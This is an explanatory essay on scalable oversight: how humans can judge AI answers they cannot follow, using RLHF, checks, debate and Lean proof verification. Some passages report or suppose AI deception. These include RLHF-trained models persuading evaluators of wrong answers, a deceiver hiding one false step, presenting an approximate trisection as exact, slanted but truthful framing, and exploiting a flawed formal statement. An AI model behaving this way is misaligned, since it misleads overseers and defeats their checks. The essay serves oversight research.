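# Scalable oversight when an AI's answers outrun human understanding

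## Overseeing an answer that the reader cannot follow

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. The supervisor, or overseer, is the person or group who must judge an AI's answer or decide whether to act on it. Examples include a programmer approving a change to a payment system and a doctor reading a suggested treatment.

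Overseers are reading less of what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam thinks that researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. Scalable oversight mostly addresses the loss of ability.

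### Training from human ratings

Human judgment is also used to train these systems, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that study, people without special expertise compared two short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and chose the one that showed better behaviour. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions were used as rewards in training. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

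*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

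The ranking step requires raters to recognise the better of two answers, but not to be able to write it. Nobody looks at most of the answers that follow. The reward model scores them in the raters' place, and the last step trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Raters' random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but when most raters make a mistake in the same direction, it remains, and the language model learns to produce more of whatever they mistook for quality.

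*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) documents the effect in models trained on an imperfect reward, which learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness rose, and wrongful approvals rose much less than under the imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, though, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators, unable to tell that the answers had improved, tended to mark themselves unsure. The comparison also required an answer key, which an overseer in real difficulty does not have.

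### From too little time to too little understanding

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out scalable oversight as a research problem in which the scarce resource was the overseer's time. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers' real goal might be a result that a user would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by pushing the mess under a rug. The robot should also throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones, and it cannot keep stopping to ask whose they are.

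The remedy Amodei and colleagues discuss at greatest length is to give the system its true reward only occasionally and have it learn from those occasions which easily obtained signals to rely on. This assumes that a person with enough time will judge correctly.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision here means labels, reward signals or critiques, and it is meant to stay reliable after models pass roughly human-level performance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires the method to remain reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

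Both meanings are still in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour as separate sources of the problem. They need different solutions, since hiring more reviewers helps with cost but does little for a proof that none of them can read. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand, and they know of no research on scaling human oversight to handle that volume. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. By their account, the protocols are still research proposals, some with promising results in limited settings.

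The overseer in these proposals often has AI help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the field as a search for techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. It also warns that developers could use the same techniques to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

### Finding an answer and checking one

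Most of these proposals rest on the hope that checking an answer takes less ability than finding it. For example, suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8051. The plain method is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The first 22 fail, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. A person who receives the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. A clever solver might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which gives the factors at once, but the check is the same however the solver found them.

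The gap between finding factors and checking them becomes enormous with larger numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) notes that recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, while confirming a proposed pair takes a split second, a difference that internet security depends on.

A slightly different question is whether 8053 has any factors other than 1 and itself. It has none, so this time there is no pair of numbers to multiply. A reader who knows only schoolroom division has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as finding the answer. Shorter certificates that a number is prime exist, but reading one takes some number theory. The work needed to check an answer therefore depends on what comes with it and on what the reader already knows.

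*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general example, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the true-or-false variables in a long formula makes the whole formula true. An AI that answers yes can provide a setting, and the overseer (or a very simple program) can check it by substituting it into the formula, though finding the setting may take far longer.

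In October 2026 OpenAI published its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow that search must be in the worst case, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the result does not show that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with a quick check also has a quick solution. The result also doesn't help with any formula a computer could store. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the new algorithm still tries every possibility whenever the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

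Outside mathematics, the pattern is less consistent. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives examples on both sides. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also observes that preparing an answer key for a competition problem, or a good set of tests for a program, can make checking easier. But whoever writes the key or the tests needs to know what a right answer looks like.

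In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that people are poor at finding every bug in a large program but much better at deciding whether something is a bug once another model has pointed to it. That seems right, and it is the main reason for using AI to help check AI. But this help covers only the bugs that the second model reports. To conclude that a program has no bugs, the overseer also needs some reason to think the second model would have found any that existed, and its reports don't provide one.

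Lechner and colleagues question how far the mathematical examples apply. Theoretical work on scalable oversight usually assumes that an AI's advantage is computational, meaning that it can search further than a person can. Lechner and colleagues think the advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not. An overseer can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors together, but if an answer rests on a regularity in biology that no human has noticed, there may be no comparable check. Although checking is easier than finding in factoring and sudoku, we can only assume the same is true for many of the questions people most want answered.

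### Three deficits

"I can't follow this" can mean at least three things, and the remedies differ.

The overseer may understand an answer but be unable to check it. Wei gives the example of an untested diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can understand the advice, but it would take years to find out whether the diet does people any good.

The overseer may be unable to understand why the answer is right. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies a 17-million-line proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the checks "do not explain the proof".

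The overseer may also be unable to state the question properly. A shopkeeper who asks for an app "with no security holes" may not know what kinds of attack it should withstand, and until somebody decides that, no answer is clearly right or wrong. The AI may not point out the problem. Ouyang and colleagues report that their model can still fail to notice when an instruction rests on a false premise.

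A person can have any one of these deficits without the others, and the common mistake is to treat one and assume that this has fixed another. This usually happens when an overseer who cannot check an answer asks the AI to explain it more simply. The explanation may make the overseer feel that they understand, but it comes from the same source as the answer, and the evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* found some wrong answers persuasive and some right ones unconvincing. A machine check has the opposite weakness, because it can establish beyond reasonable doubt that an answer is correct even when the question it answers is not the one anyone meant to ask.

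### Honest error and deliberate deception

Bowman and colleagues mention two situations in which oversight has to work, one where the model has knowledge or abilities that people lack and one where it is trying to mislead them. Some procedures work only in the first situation.

In an example from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, a group of non-clinicians wants reliable medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal of outdated or mistaken writing. The group could try asking the same question in many different ways and accepting only answers that stay the same. This catches errors that vary with the wording, but it misses misconceptions that the model repeats every time, and a model trying to deceive the group would keep its answers consistent.

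Spot checks have a similar limit. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a reviewer reads 50 of them, picked at random. If carelessness has left 40 false steps, the reviewer has about an 88% chance of reading at least one. If there is only one false step, the chance is 5%. Careless work often contains several errors, but a deceiver needs only one and can put it in a step that looks dull.

Training from human ratings produces mistakes that fall between ordinary error and deception. The models that learned to persuade evaluators of wrong answers could have done so without intending to deceive. Training rewarded answers that raters approved, so the errors that survived were disproportionately ones that raters miss. For an overseer choosing a procedure, this is closer to deception than to ordinary error, because the mistakes are no longer random with respect to what the overseer would notice.

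True statements can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a procedure may reach the correct verdict, and each report in it may be accurate on its own, while the AI is still free to choose which further information the overseer sees and how to frame it. The overseer then gets the right answer but a slanted view of what it means.

### The order of the steps

It makes sense to start with the question, because an error there affects every later step. Machine checking comes next where it is available, because a sound proof checker rejects a false step whether the AI made it by accident or on purpose. The later steps depend more on human judgment. An overseer will rarely need all of them, and each can fail without anyone noticing if its assumption is false.

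| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Check the question | The overseer, or someone the overseer can consult, has the prerequisites: the concepts and facts needed to notice that the question rests on a mistake. |
| Certify the answer by machine | Somebody can write the question in a formal language, and the formal version means what the overseer meant. |
| Split the question into parts (decomposition) | The parts are small enough for a person to answer directly, and their answers combine into a sound answer to the whole. Some questions do not split this way, and the overseer has to recognise them. |
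| Have a second AI challenge the answer (debate) | A false answer is harder to defend than to expose, and the judge can recognise a flaw once a debater points to it. |
| Test the judges, for instance by having experts score non-experts afterwards (sandwiching) | Judges who do well where experts know the answer will also do well where nobody does. |
| Learn what is missing | An explanation exists that a person can absorb in the time available. |
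| Decide whether to act | The overseer can estimate what a wrong answer would cost, and what waiting would cost. |

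## Checking the question first: missing prerequisites and layered corrections

An overseer can ask a mistaken question, get a correct answer and be no better off. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks the main obstacle to handing difficult intellectual work to AI is the ignorance of the person asking for it. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, but its argument applies to any work that the person requesting it could not do themselves.

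### The client who wants seven lines

Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch, "The Expert", in which a client orders seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can draw this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

On a flat sheet of paper, at most two lines can all be perpendicular to each other, because a third line perpendicular to one of them is parallel to the other. Ordinary space allows three, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room. Each additional line needs a new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so seven lines need seven dimensions, and the problem with the ink would still remain.

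The job can then go wrong in several ways. The expert may hand over work that looks right to the client and hide its flaws. A well-meaning expert may ignore the incoherent parts of the request, do what seems sensible and misjudge what the client wanted. Or the expert and the client may each wrongly believe they have understood the other, which Wentworth calls the illusion of transparency.

In the essay's main AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model only predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model's internals reports, correctly, that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and the boss concludes that they can trust the answer. But the answer wasn't an estimate of whether people would be happy. This example suits the plain text predictors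 of a few years ago better than today's assistants, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler. Still, people can make the same mistake with any check if it finds no problem and nobody notices that it tested something else.

Hiring a better expert does not solve the client's problem, because recognising one takes some expertise. Wentworth quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who argues that managers without taste can't pick a good designer from a portfolio. With AI, people choose which behaviour to prompt or reward, and a rater who can't tell expert writing from confident nonsense will reward some of each.

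The usual remedy for a badly specified job is to try something, see what breaks and fix it. This requires the client to notice that something has broken, which Wentworth's clients can't do. He claims only that people who know too little to commission a job well often can't tell when it has gone badly.

Better interfaces help with some of this. Wentworth retells a story about a bomber with identical levers, side by side, for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever. But the designer of such a fix has to know which mistakes to expect. The wheel also relied on pilots already knowing what landing gear was. A clearer interface does little about a long inferential distance, where a person has to learn many intermediate concepts, each needed to understand the next.

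### Longer distances

A commenter on the same forum imagined a much wider gap in understanding, in which Aristotle commissions a quantum computer from modern physicists. Aristotle doesn't know what to ask for because he lacks the concepts to say what the machine is for. He can't check the work either, because he is wrong about which of the physicists' assumptions are true. He would do better to learn quantum mechanics first, perhaps from the physicists, though the commenter expected him to raise mistaken philosophical objections throughout. The commenter also doubted that alignment is this kind of problem. It might be long and laborious without requiring any idea that people today would struggle to follow, in which case the analogy proves much less.

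*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky published by the research institute MIRI, is about people trying to solve a problem without the concepts it requires. It takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's account of gravity. Alfonso thinks that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing at it, going up and adjusting on the way. Beth's institute is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon would have to fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

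Some of Alfonso's objections, such as those about wind and stabilising fins, would be reasonable if the plan were nearly right. Others reveal a more basic mistake. When Beth mentions that nobody can explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, he answers that the Sun has been circling the Earth for a long time. Advice about fins can't help him until he gives up that belief. When Beth asks him to sketch his rocket's path, he says, "It goes from the Earth to the Moon." Beth complains that plans like this are too vague for anyone to prove wrong.

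The dialogue is fiction, and its readers know from the start that Beth is right, so it explains a position without giving much evidence for it. A reply, *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, accepts that the theory of orbits would have been useful for reaching the Moon but points out that many other problems also needed solving. The dialogue is also an imperfect analogy for scalable oversight, because Beth's team needs the missing concepts to solve the problem itself. If an AI worked out the orbit and the course to the Moon, the rocket could arrive even if Alfonso understood neither.

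### A layered correction in full

In a layered correction, correcting one error reveals a deeper assumption, and the first correction makes no sense until that assumption is corrected too. A problem from Greek geometry is a good example because every layer has a definite answer.

Suppose someone asks an AI how to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The AI replies that there is no way. The asker takes this to mean that nobody has found a way yet, and suggests that a more powerful model should keep looking.

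That suggestion is sensible if failed attempts are the only evidence that something can't be done. So the asker first has to accept that people can prove that something is impossible. A small example may be enough to show this. Nobody will ever find two even numbers with an odd sum, because each even number is twice a whole number, so their sum is also twice a whole number. The proof covers every pair, including those nobody has tried.

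The asker may accept this and still not see how it could apply to drawings, since there are infinitely many possible constructions, some of them millions of steps long. But every construction corresponds to a calculation. We can put the drawing on graph paper and start with two points a distance of 1 apart. Every new point is then where two lines, a line and a circle, or two circles cross. Finding where two lines cross takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Circles lead to quadratic equations, which add square roots. So any length a construction produces, no matter how many steps it takes, can be calculated from the number 1 using those four operations and square roots.

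The next step turns an angle into a length. Constructing an angle of 60° is easy, since every corner of an equilateral triangle is one. Trisecting it would give an angle of 20°. Marking a distance of 1 along one arm of that angle, and dropping a perpendicular to the other arm, would then give a length of cos 20°. A standard identity states that cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Setting θ to 20°, writing x for cos 20° and using the fact that cos 60° is ½ gives

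8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0.

The degree of a number is the highest power in the simplest equation with whole-number coefficients that has the number as a solution. Numbers that come from square roots alone have a degree that is a power of two, such as 1, 2, 4 or 8. If this cubic equation does not break into simpler factors, cos 20° has degree 3, so no construction can produce it.

The cubic doesn't factor. Writing y for 2x turns the equation into y³ − 3y − 1 = 0. If that had a simpler factor, one of its solutions would be a whole number or a fraction, and the only candidates are 1 and −1. They make the left-hand side −3 and 1, so neither is a solution.

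An asker who doubts the rule about powers of two can use a proof that avoids it. Suppose that square roots could produce a solution for y, and choose the solution that needs the fewest. It needs at least one square root, because no fraction solves the equation. Write it as a + b√c, where √c is the last square root taken. Substituting it into the equation gives a result of the form P + Q√c = 0, which is possible only if P and Q are both zero, so a − b√c is also a solution. The equation has no y² term, so its three solutions add up to zero, and the third must be −2a. But −2a needs fewer square roots than the solution we chose, which is a contradiction, so square roots cannot produce any solution.

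So nobody can trisect 60° with these tools, which rules out a method that works for every angle. Pierre Wantzel published a proof in 1837, more than two thousand years after Greek geometers began working on the problem.

An asker could object at almost any point, and the objection usually gives away which assumption is still in place.

| Objection | Assumption behind it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
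| "Nobody has found a way yet." | Only failed attempts can count against a method. | A small impossibility proof, such as the one about even numbers. |
| "You can't have tried every construction." | Constructions have nothing in common. | The link between constructions and square roots. |
| "The equation has a solution, about 0.94, so the angle exists." | If a length exists, these tools can construct it. | The difference between having a value and being reachable by square roots. |
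| "I can trisect a right angle." | A method for some angles will extend to all of them. | Rereading the word "any". An angle of 30° is constructible and one of 20° is not. |
| "I measured the result and it was right." | A drawing can show that a method is exact. | Calculating the error. |
| "It works if I put two marks on the ruler." | The choice of tools is a detail. | Agreeing. It does work, but it answers a different question. |

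An explanation that addresses the wrong layer of a misunderstanding helps very little. Somebody who thinks "impossible" means "not found yet" will see the cubic equation as only a complicated account of why people have failed so far.

An AI could easily exploit the objection about measuring, on purpose or not. Compass and straightedge can halve any angle, so they can also take a quarter of it, then a quarter of that quarter, and so on. The first five pieces add up to 341/1024 of the angle, which is very nearly a third. For an angle of 60°, the result is about 19.98° instead of 20°. If the arms of the angle are 10 cm long, the line is out of place by about 0.03 mm, much less than the width of a pencil line. If an AI offered this as an exact method, it would pass any test the asker could carry out with a protractor. Like Wentworth's client, the asker would have a product that looks right and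 no visible failure to learn from.

The asker may only have wanted to cut a piece of wood. In that case they didn't need the proof. The approximate method is good enough, and a protractor is better. The AI can't tell from the words "trisect any angle" which answer is wanted, so either it has to ask or the asker has to specify.

### Children who heard that the Earth is round

The best-known evidence that people accept a correction but keep the assumption behind it comes from developmental psychology. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed 60 American children, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades (roughly ages 6 to 11). Each child answered 48 questions, according to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*.

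Some questions were about facts, such as the Earth's shape, and others were about situations the children had probably never discussed with an adult, such as whether someone who walked for many days would reach the edge. *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy* (Vosniadou, 1989) reports early results from the same project, which show a large gap between answers to the two kinds of question. All but one of the first-graders said the Earth was round or a circle, yet 60% of the six-year-olds said it had an edge. Asked about a man standing at the bottom of the Earth, 30% of the first-graders thought he would fall off, but 75% of the six-year-olds thought a ball he dropped would fall away from the Earth. All the ten-year-olds said the Earth moves, but only 70% used its movement to explain day and night.

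Vosniadou and Brewer argued that many of these children were answering consistently, from a picture that combined what adults had told them with what they could see. Twelve of the 60 seemed to think of the Earth as a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Eight pictured two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot. Four pictured a ball flattened at the top and bottom, with people living on the flattened parts. Another 23 pictured the ordinary globe, one child pictured a flat rectangle, and one pictured a flat disc. The researchers could find no single picture behind the answers of the remaining 11.

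*Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle* (Vosniadou and Brewer, 1994) traces these combinations to two assumptions, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who believes in two Earths keeps both assumptions and applies the new information to a different object. A child who believes the Earth is hollow has accepted that it can float in space without support, but still thinks that people on the outside would fall off. This child can't make sense of "people live all around the outside" until they understand "down" as "towards the centre". Repeating that the Earth is round would not help, since the child already agrees.

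*Beyond two modes of thought* reprints the counts by school year. Across the three grades, the number of children with the correct picture rose from 3 to 8 to 12, while the number with a hollow Earth rose from 2 to 4 to 6. Each grade had different children, so the figures can't show that any child believed in a hollow Earth before reaching the right answer. But they suggest that this kind of misunderstanding can become more common as people learn more.

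Other researchers dispute whether the children ever pictured the Earth as hollow or double. *Children's understanding of the earth in a multicultural community* (Nobes, Moore and colleagues, 2003) found no evidence of these ideas. Children in that study chose from three-dimensional models and a fixed set of answers, and their combinations of answers seemed to be what one would expect from children who knew some separate facts but had not yet connected them.

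In *Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022) then gave a French version of the original task to 44 astronomers and astronomy students at observatories in Paris and Toulouse. They could classify the answers of 42. Even when they counted each person's most scientific answer, they classified only 18 as having a scientific picture of the Earth and the rest as inconsistent. When asked whether the Earth has an end or edge, 21 answered yes and 25 answered no. A group of six- and seven-year-olds in an earlier study had given more scientific answers than the astronomers did. The children had taken a reworded version of the task that began by asking them to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship.

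This is strong evidence that the original questions were bad, but weaker evidence that the children had no misconceptions. None of the astronomers was classified as believing in a hollow Earth or two Earths, although some non-scientists in earlier work by Nobes and Panagiotaki drew such pictures. Baldy criticizes both camps because drawings and open questions are hard to interpret and picking from a list does not require real understanding. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses Darcy, a child in the original study who seems to contradict herself about whether the Earth is round. She is consistent in her own terms, because by "earth" she means the planet and by "ground" the flat thing she stands on. The dispute continues, but according to *Social interaction and conceptual change pave the way away from children's misconceptions* (2019), the vast majority of researchers on children's astronomy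 still think that children's ideas are coherent, like a theory.

The figure of 12 hollow Earths is very weak evidence. Both camps can still agree that a child may answer "What shape is the Earth?" correctly without being able to work out what the answer implies. They disagree about whether such a child has the wrong picture or only part of the right one.

### Four meanings of "out of reach"

All these examples rest on the claim that a deep problem may stay unsolvable until somebody has grasped some simpler prerequisites. "Unsolvable" could mean that nobody can solve the problem, or that the asker can't pose it, check an answer, or use one.

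A problem can have a solution before the asker understands it. The solver needs the right concepts, as Beth argues, but the solver need not be the asker. Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and the proof that Lean certified in 2026 did not depend on whether its readers could follow it.

The argument that the asker can't pose the problem is much stronger, at least for some problems. The client with the seven lines and Aristotle with his quantum computer both fail before any work has started. This happens when the missing concept is part of the request itself, as "secure" is in a request for a secure app, or "safe" in a request for a safe AI. Depth alone doesn't cause it, since the Greeks posed the trisection problem exactly, and anyone who has used a compass can understand it.

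Whether the asker can check an answer depends on the answer's form. An asker who doesn't know what an impossibility proof is can't check one, and probably won't realise what is missing. Once the asker understands that idea, the rest is mostly school algebra. A machine can also do much of the checking if somebody has stated the question correctly.

Using an answer can take very little understanding. Someone who believes that trisecting any angle with a compass and straightedge is impossible can stop trying and use a protractor. But that belief alone doesn't let them work out whether the same tools could divide any angle into five equal parts. Likewise, a child who has only learned the word "round" can't work out whether the Earth has an edge. An overseer who will follow a recommendation once, in the situation it was written for, therefore needs fewer prerequisites than one who will have to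 adapt it.

### Replies to the client argument

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Wentworth's essay and found it uncharitable. Kosoy accepts that an ignorant client may misread an expert, or believe a foolish or malicious one, without noticing the mistake. But people who hope to outsource research to AI are assuming that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, Kosoy argues, open debate wouldn't work at all, and someone who had really solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone who hadn't.

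The trisection proof illustrates Kosoy's principle, since it took more than two thousand years to find but a patient reader can follow it. The principle helps less when the question is wrong. The client in the sketch had a correct explanation available that was far easier to follow than to invent, and still came away believing the lines could be drawn.

Several readers of the essay objected more bluntly that people routinely outsource work they can't do themselves. No single person could design a modern phone or airliner, yet companies sell both, and a buyer who knows nothing about electronics can still tell whether a phone makes calls. The essay's author answered that most successful outsourcing involves fairly standardised work, where other experts can spot a bad job even if the client can't. Placebos easily fool patients, for example, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should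 work. The author's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired a developer to build a simple app to track customers, and it was a mess. Another reader pointed out that people don't need to know how to code to notice that an app is slow. The author agreed and said that the uncle had noticed, but that he couldn't pick a competent developer in advance or tell how much better the app could have been.

Both sides seem right about different jobs. Outsourcing works when faults are visible in the product or when a profession polices its members, and much ordinary work meets at least one of these conditions. An AI's answer to a new research question may meet neither. One reader complained that the argument would rule out problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, which mathematicians know how to define. The author replied that in those cases somebody has already stated the problem formally,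 whereas in practice it is often hard to tell whether the statement matches what people want.

Kosoy sees two difficulties with training an AI to explain its answers so well that the client's ignorance stops mattering. First, developers would have to train the explainer on subjects where they can judge the explanations, then hope that it does as well on a subject where they can't. Second, a reckless organisation could consult its AI, receive a reckless plan and follow it. Kosoy thinks outsourcing might still be of some use to a cautious organisation that moves one step at a time, reflects on each proposal for a long time, and has strong protections against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

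Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. In his example, a boss who had thought about ways an AI could go wrong besides deception would be more likely to spot the mistake, though far from certain to. The argument is less bleak than the sketch because an overseer can ask a better question without knowing as much as the expert.

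### Signs of an unsound question

The French study shows that experts can answer a bad question without objecting to it. When the questionnaire asked astronomers what is below the Earth, only five gave no answer. Yet when the researchers invited comments, 41% of the astronomers said they had found the question difficult to answer, and some said "below the earth" made no sense. Anyone reading only the answers would have missed most of this. An overseer should therefore ask an AI what is wrong with a question separately from asking for the answer, and preferably beforehand. The question may still be flawed if the AI reports no problem, since a model can miss a false premise, as Ouyang and colleagues found with theirs.

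Several of the astronomers' complaints were about missing comparisons. The Sun moves relative to other stars, so "Does the sun move?" has no definite answer unless we specify relative to what. Other complaints were about words with two meanings, such as "edge", which could mean the limit of a solid object or a place to fall off. The overseer can ask the AI which words in the question have more than one reasonable meaning, and how the answer would change with each. It also helps to ask the AI the same question in several separate sessions and compare the interpretations behind the replies. If competent answers split almost evenly, as the astronomers' did over whether the Earth has an edge, the cause is more likely to be the wording than the facts.

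Another bad sign is an asker who can't describe a wrong answer. Alfonso's rocket "goes from the Earth to the Moon", a description that doesn't rule out any sketch of a path. The overseer might ask the AI for two answers that differ in an important way, then try to say which would be acceptable and why. Gwern, who writes about AI, suggests asking whether one could outsource the job to a human who worked for free. If not, the problem may be the job or the request, and a more capable model may not help.

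Sometimes the only sign of a problem is that the AI has answered a different question without saying so. Asked to trisect an angle exactly with a compass and unmarked straightedge, it may give an approximate method or one that uses a marked ruler. It helps to ask "Which of my conditions does this answer fail to meet?" even when the answer looks complete. If the AI says that something can't be done, the overseer should find out whether someone has proved it impossible or people have only failed so far.

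The sign that layered corrections are needed is that the overseer accepts each correction and then objects on a different subject. A longer explanation of the original answer is then unlikely to help. The overseer should instead ask the AI, "What would I have to believe for my objection to make sense, and is it true?" The reply may also be wrong, and an AI can reject a good question, so the overseer should ask for a case small enough to try by hand. The client who wanted seven perpendicular lines could have drawn two on a sheet of paper and tried to add a third.

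## Certifying an answer by machine when nobody understands it

An overseer with a sound question can sometimes have a computer check the answer, even if nobody has followed the reasoning behind it. Someone must first write the question in a formal language, and the answer must be a formal proof, in which every step reduces to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory check such a proof by hand, but that the number of steps makes software necessary in practice.

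Mathematicians were checking proofs they didn't fully understand before AI began writing proofs. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems. According to a presentation from the Lean (2026) project, Johan Commelin led a team that verified and simplified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it.

### How a proof checker works

A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. The beginner's example in overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* is a theorem that 2 equals 2. If an author has no proof yet, they can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean will process the file with a warning.

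In *Lean*, an introduction to the language he created, Leonardo de Moura defines a number n as odd if n equals 2k + 1 for some natural number k. To prove that 3 is odd, a user supplies 1 as the value of k. Lean computes that 2 × 1 + 1 is 3 and accepts the proof. If the user supplies 2 instead, the result is 5 and Lean rejects the proof.

Longer proofs work on the same principle. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text, and report an error when a function that takes a number is given text. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof of it as an item of that type. A theorem of the form "if A, then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If an author applies the theorem without having proved A, the types don't match and the check fails.

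A program called the kernel makes this check. It goes through the definitions and theorems in order, and each may use only what the kernel has already accepted. Everything else, including the AI that wrote the proof and the tools that helped, only produces candidates for the kernel to accept or reject.

Authors can also build on theorems that others have proved. The main collection is Mathlib, which Hales says contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

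Writing formal proofs used to take too long for most purposes. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that, as a result, researchers now use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before anyone has written an explanation of it.

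### A proof released without a paper

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. This function takes complex numbers as input and encodes the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a known family of exceptions, every input at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the number mathematicians expect.

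On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note, with no paper. Alpöge had also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it would be wrong to post something so unreadable. He writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas and that Claude then far outpaced him. He hopes to explain the argument in time, but when he released the proof he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it and was himself relying on the machine check.

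The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They used four questions from the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release. The questions are meant for anyone who hears that a computer has checked a proof.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

Buzzard gives a plausible attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles it because it is grammatical.

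Someone would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet both conditions. The statement would then have no counterexamples, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of it. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might well find that proof and stop there.

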